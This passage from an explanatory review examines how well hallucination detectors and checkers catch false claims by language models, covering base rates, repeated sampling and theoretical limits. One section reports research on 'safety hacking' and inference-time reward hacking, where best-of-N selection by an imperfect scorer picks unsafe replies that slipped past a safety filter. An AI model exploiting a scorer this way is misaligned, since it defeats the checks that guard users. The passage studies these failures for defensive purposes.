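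| Type of error | Jev | Perplexity's decision model | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 75% | 79% | 82% |
| Invents or overstates facts | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Conflicts with the source or lacks its support | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Contradicts itself | 69% | 73% | 77% |
| Breaks an instruction | 62% | 71% | 79% |

The three models with equal scores for errors against a source behaved very differently. Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the faulty texts and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

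The checkers' confidence is a limited guide to which verdicts are wrong. GPT-6 Sol's confidence scores were at least 90% for 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. The decision models were less overconfident, so Liu and colleagues passed the least certain cases from one decision model to another. This matched or beat GPT-6 Sol on the first three types of error at 1% to 3% of its cost, but barely helped with the last two.

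Accuracy also varies by subject and task. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The next table shows AUC scores for answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model. AUC is the chance that a hallucinated answer gets a higher risk score than a correct one.

| Task | Model's stated confidence | Best detector for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 59% | 88% |
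| Answering from retrieved documents | 68% | 84% |
| Mathematics | 59% | 83% |
| Science problems | 51% | 81% |
| General question answering | 64% | 78% |
| Reading in several languages | 65% | 75% |
| Writing code | 61% | 69% |
| Summarizing news | 54% | 67% |

The last column overstates performance because it shows the best detector for each task, chosen after testing. MIND, a detector that reads the model's hidden states, came first in four of the eight rows but scored only 54% on code. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so some of the detectors' apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

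Some detectors need neither hidden states nor a source. The method in *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) turns each important detail of a text into a question for a language model and compares the answer with the text. If the text says that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006, but the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, the method flags an error. Like the frequency scores used for conformal filtering, this method misses errors the model makes every time. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) finds that comparison with outside evidence exposes such errors most directly.

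Average accuracy can also hide errors on the most important claims. In Niwa and colleagues' test, all six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones, although the difference was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 judged 67% of the direct answers correctly and 77% of the supplementary claims.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows that people who agree that a text contains an error often mark different words. One annotator's markings, scored against the majority of the others, had an F1 of 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 for overlapping characters. A detector with a low score on exact matches may therefore be about as good as a person.

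### When most claims are true

How useful a checker is depends on how many of the claims are false. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, it removes 80 false claims and 45 true ones. Of the 875 claims left, 20 (2.3%) are false.

The table shows results for the same checker at other starting rates. The rates of 93% (on trick questions) and 2.5% (on multiple-choice questions) are extremes from *HalluScan* (2026), which tested small models.

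| False claims per 1,000 | False claims removed | True claims removed | Share of removals that are true | Share of remaining claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 930 | 744 | 3.5 | 0.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% | 2.3% |
| 25 | 20 | 49 | 71% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 86% | 0.2% |

A filter that works well on a weak model can do more harm than good on a strong one. With only 10 false claims to catch, the filter must flag fewer than 0.8% of the true claims for most of its removals to be right.

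The two checkers that both scored 83% would filter text very differently. If 100 of 1,000 texts were faulty, Perplexity's model would remove about 69 of them and 29 sound texts, leaving 3.5% of the remaining texts faulty. GPT-6 Sol would remove 94 faulty texts and 259 sound ones, leaving 0.9% faulty. GPT-6 Sol's result might suit a medical reference work but not a general chatbot.

False blocks also add up over a long text. If a checker tests 20 good steps and has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking each one, the chance that it blocks at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. To bring this down to 5%, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.26%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If they always occurred together, only 5% of the texts would be affected, but the checker would block every step in them.

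### Repeated sampling finds the blind spots

Drawing answers until one passes can yield mostly false ones when true answers are rare, as in the obscure bridge example in the first section. The same happens with the checker above, which accepts 20% of false answers and 95% of true ones, if the model answers a hard question falsely 90% of the time. The probability that a draw is false and accepted is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that it is true and accepted is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so about 65% of the accepted answers are false.

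This assumes that the draws are independent and that the checker's error rates don't change between draws. The effect of a second check also depends on whether the checker's mistakes are random. If they are, requiring two passes lowers the share of false answers to about 29%. But suppose the model has five equally common false answers, and the checker always rejects four of them and always passes the fifth. The average error rate is the same, but a second check passes the fifth answer again. A different checker helps only if it rejects false answers that the first one passes.

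Choosing the best of the accepted replies can make matters worse. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied systems that draw N replies, discard those that a safety filter rejects and return the remaining reply that a second model rates highest. They call it safety hacking when the chosen reply passes the filter but is unsafe.

In the simulation, 39% of replies were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The scorer rated unsafe replies lower on average, but its errors varied five times as much on them as on safe replies. A few unsafe replies therefore got extremely high scores, and drawing more replies made it more likely that one of these would be selected. The rate of safety hacking rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted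 replies kept the rate near 2.3%.

The effect was smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 replies from a Qwen model for each of 714 harmful or adversarial prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3 and used a separate classifier to judge the replies returned. With the Beaver scorer, the share of unsafe replies rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With the newer Skywork scorer, it fell to 6.8%, although the replies and the filter were the same. More sampling can therefore make the returned replies more or less safe depending on the scorer, so testing the filter alone will not show which will happen.

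Wachi and colleagues also tried limiting how strongly the scorer could favour any reply. This kept the rate closer to that of random choice with Beaver, but with Skywork the rate was 8.7%, worse than when taking the highest-scoring reply. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for some common selection methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection by an imperfect scorer becomes stronger. A developer could therefore look for the best setting, but would need a measure of quality more reliable than the scorer.

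### Learning from correct examples alone

Developers can train checkers on examples, and some theory covers which examples they need. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the task as a game. The game has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly chooses the real world and shows the detector its true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. The detector can look up whether a statement is true in any given world on the list and whether the chatbot would produce it. After each example, the detector guesses whether the chatbot ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

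For many lists of worlds, no detector can succeed. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the chatbot produces all of them. In one possible world they are all true, and in each of the others only a finite set is true. The adversary shows statement 1 repeatedly. Since it may be the only true statement, the detector must eventually guess that the chatbot hallucinates. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector again guesses that the chatbot hallucinates, then statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement is true, so the detector has wrongly guessed that the chatbot hallucinates infinitely many times.

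A test for truth is hard to write because true examples can never rule out a world in which more is true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) traces this problem to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learning a language from examples. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations is possible exactly when a learner could work out from true examples alone which world is the real one. A learner that has identified the real world can check the chatbot's statements against it. Conversely, a learner that has a hallucination detector can identify the real world by treating each possible world as a chatbot. The examples eventually eliminate worlds that lack a true statement, and the detector eliminates those that contain every true statement and some false ones.

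Karbasi and colleagues give one incorrect illustration of their theorem. They suppose that the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, and claim that no detector exists for this case. But the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals the unknown number, and that number determines which statements are true. The theorem does not depend on this illustration.

Labelled errors remove the difficulty. In a second version of the game, the adversary shows the detector every statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector raises the alarm as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the chatbot would produce. Such a statement eventually appears if the chatbot hallucinates, and otherwise the alarm never sounds. This works for every countable list of worlds.

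Neither result is much help in estimating the accuracy of a particular detector. The impossibility result concerns detectors that must eventually be right for every possible world, so it does not rule out one that catches 80% of errors on ordinary questions. The possibility result assumes error-free labels for every statement and sets no limit on how long the detector may take. Its detector only looks up these labels, whereas a useful one has to judge statements that nobody has labelled. The detector also judges the chatbot as a whole, while a filter has to judge each claim. The game also leaves out prompts and computing time, and even an exact test is useless as a filter if it takes too long to run.

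The results do give a reason to include errors in the training data, as RIPA and PrefixNLI do with invented ones. Experiments only partly support this. In Li and colleagues' question-answering tests with Qwen3-14B, a detector called SAPLMA, trained on labelled true and false statements, scored 74%, while two that learned without such labels scored 62% and 57%. But MIND, which also learned without them, scored 78%. Good labels are also expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim.

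### When checking is easier than writing

In the game without labels, detecting errors is harder than writing true statements. Karbasi and colleagues cite a proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that a program can learn to produce new true statements for any countable list of worlds, provided each world has infinitely many true statements. Writing is easier because the program can keep to safe statements, while a detector has to judge whatever the chatbot produces. With outside evidence, checking can be much easier than writing. A historian may need days in an archive to work out when a bridge opened, but anyone with the right document can confirm the date in seconds.

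Niwa and colleagues measured how much evidence helps. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three verdicts; random guessing scores about 0.31. Without evidence, GPT-5.1 scored 0.56 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.59. With the deciding passage, they scored 0.78 and 0.76. When the models had to find that passage among extracts from up to ten pages, both scored 0.71. A real system would also have to find the pages, which this test supplied. The models could still read the evidence better. When two other people labelled 50 of the claims from the same passages, both agreed with the original label on 94% of them.

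Formal proofs are the clearest example of text that is easier to check than to produce. A proof can be extremely hard to find, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception to their warning about resampling, because these never accept an invalid proof. More attempts can then only raise the chance of finding a valid one, though they use more computing.

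Some factual claims allow a similar test. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with filed company data and uses a solver to check whether the numbers are consistent. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, so it probably accepts less than about 0.5% of incorrect claims of that kind. Its usefulness also depends on how many correct claims it accepts.

A solver or proof checker can test only the formal version of a claim, so someone still has to translate the sentence correctly and supply true premises. For example, a solver can confirm that a bridge that opened in 1937 had its 89th anniversary in 2026, but the opening year has to come from a record.
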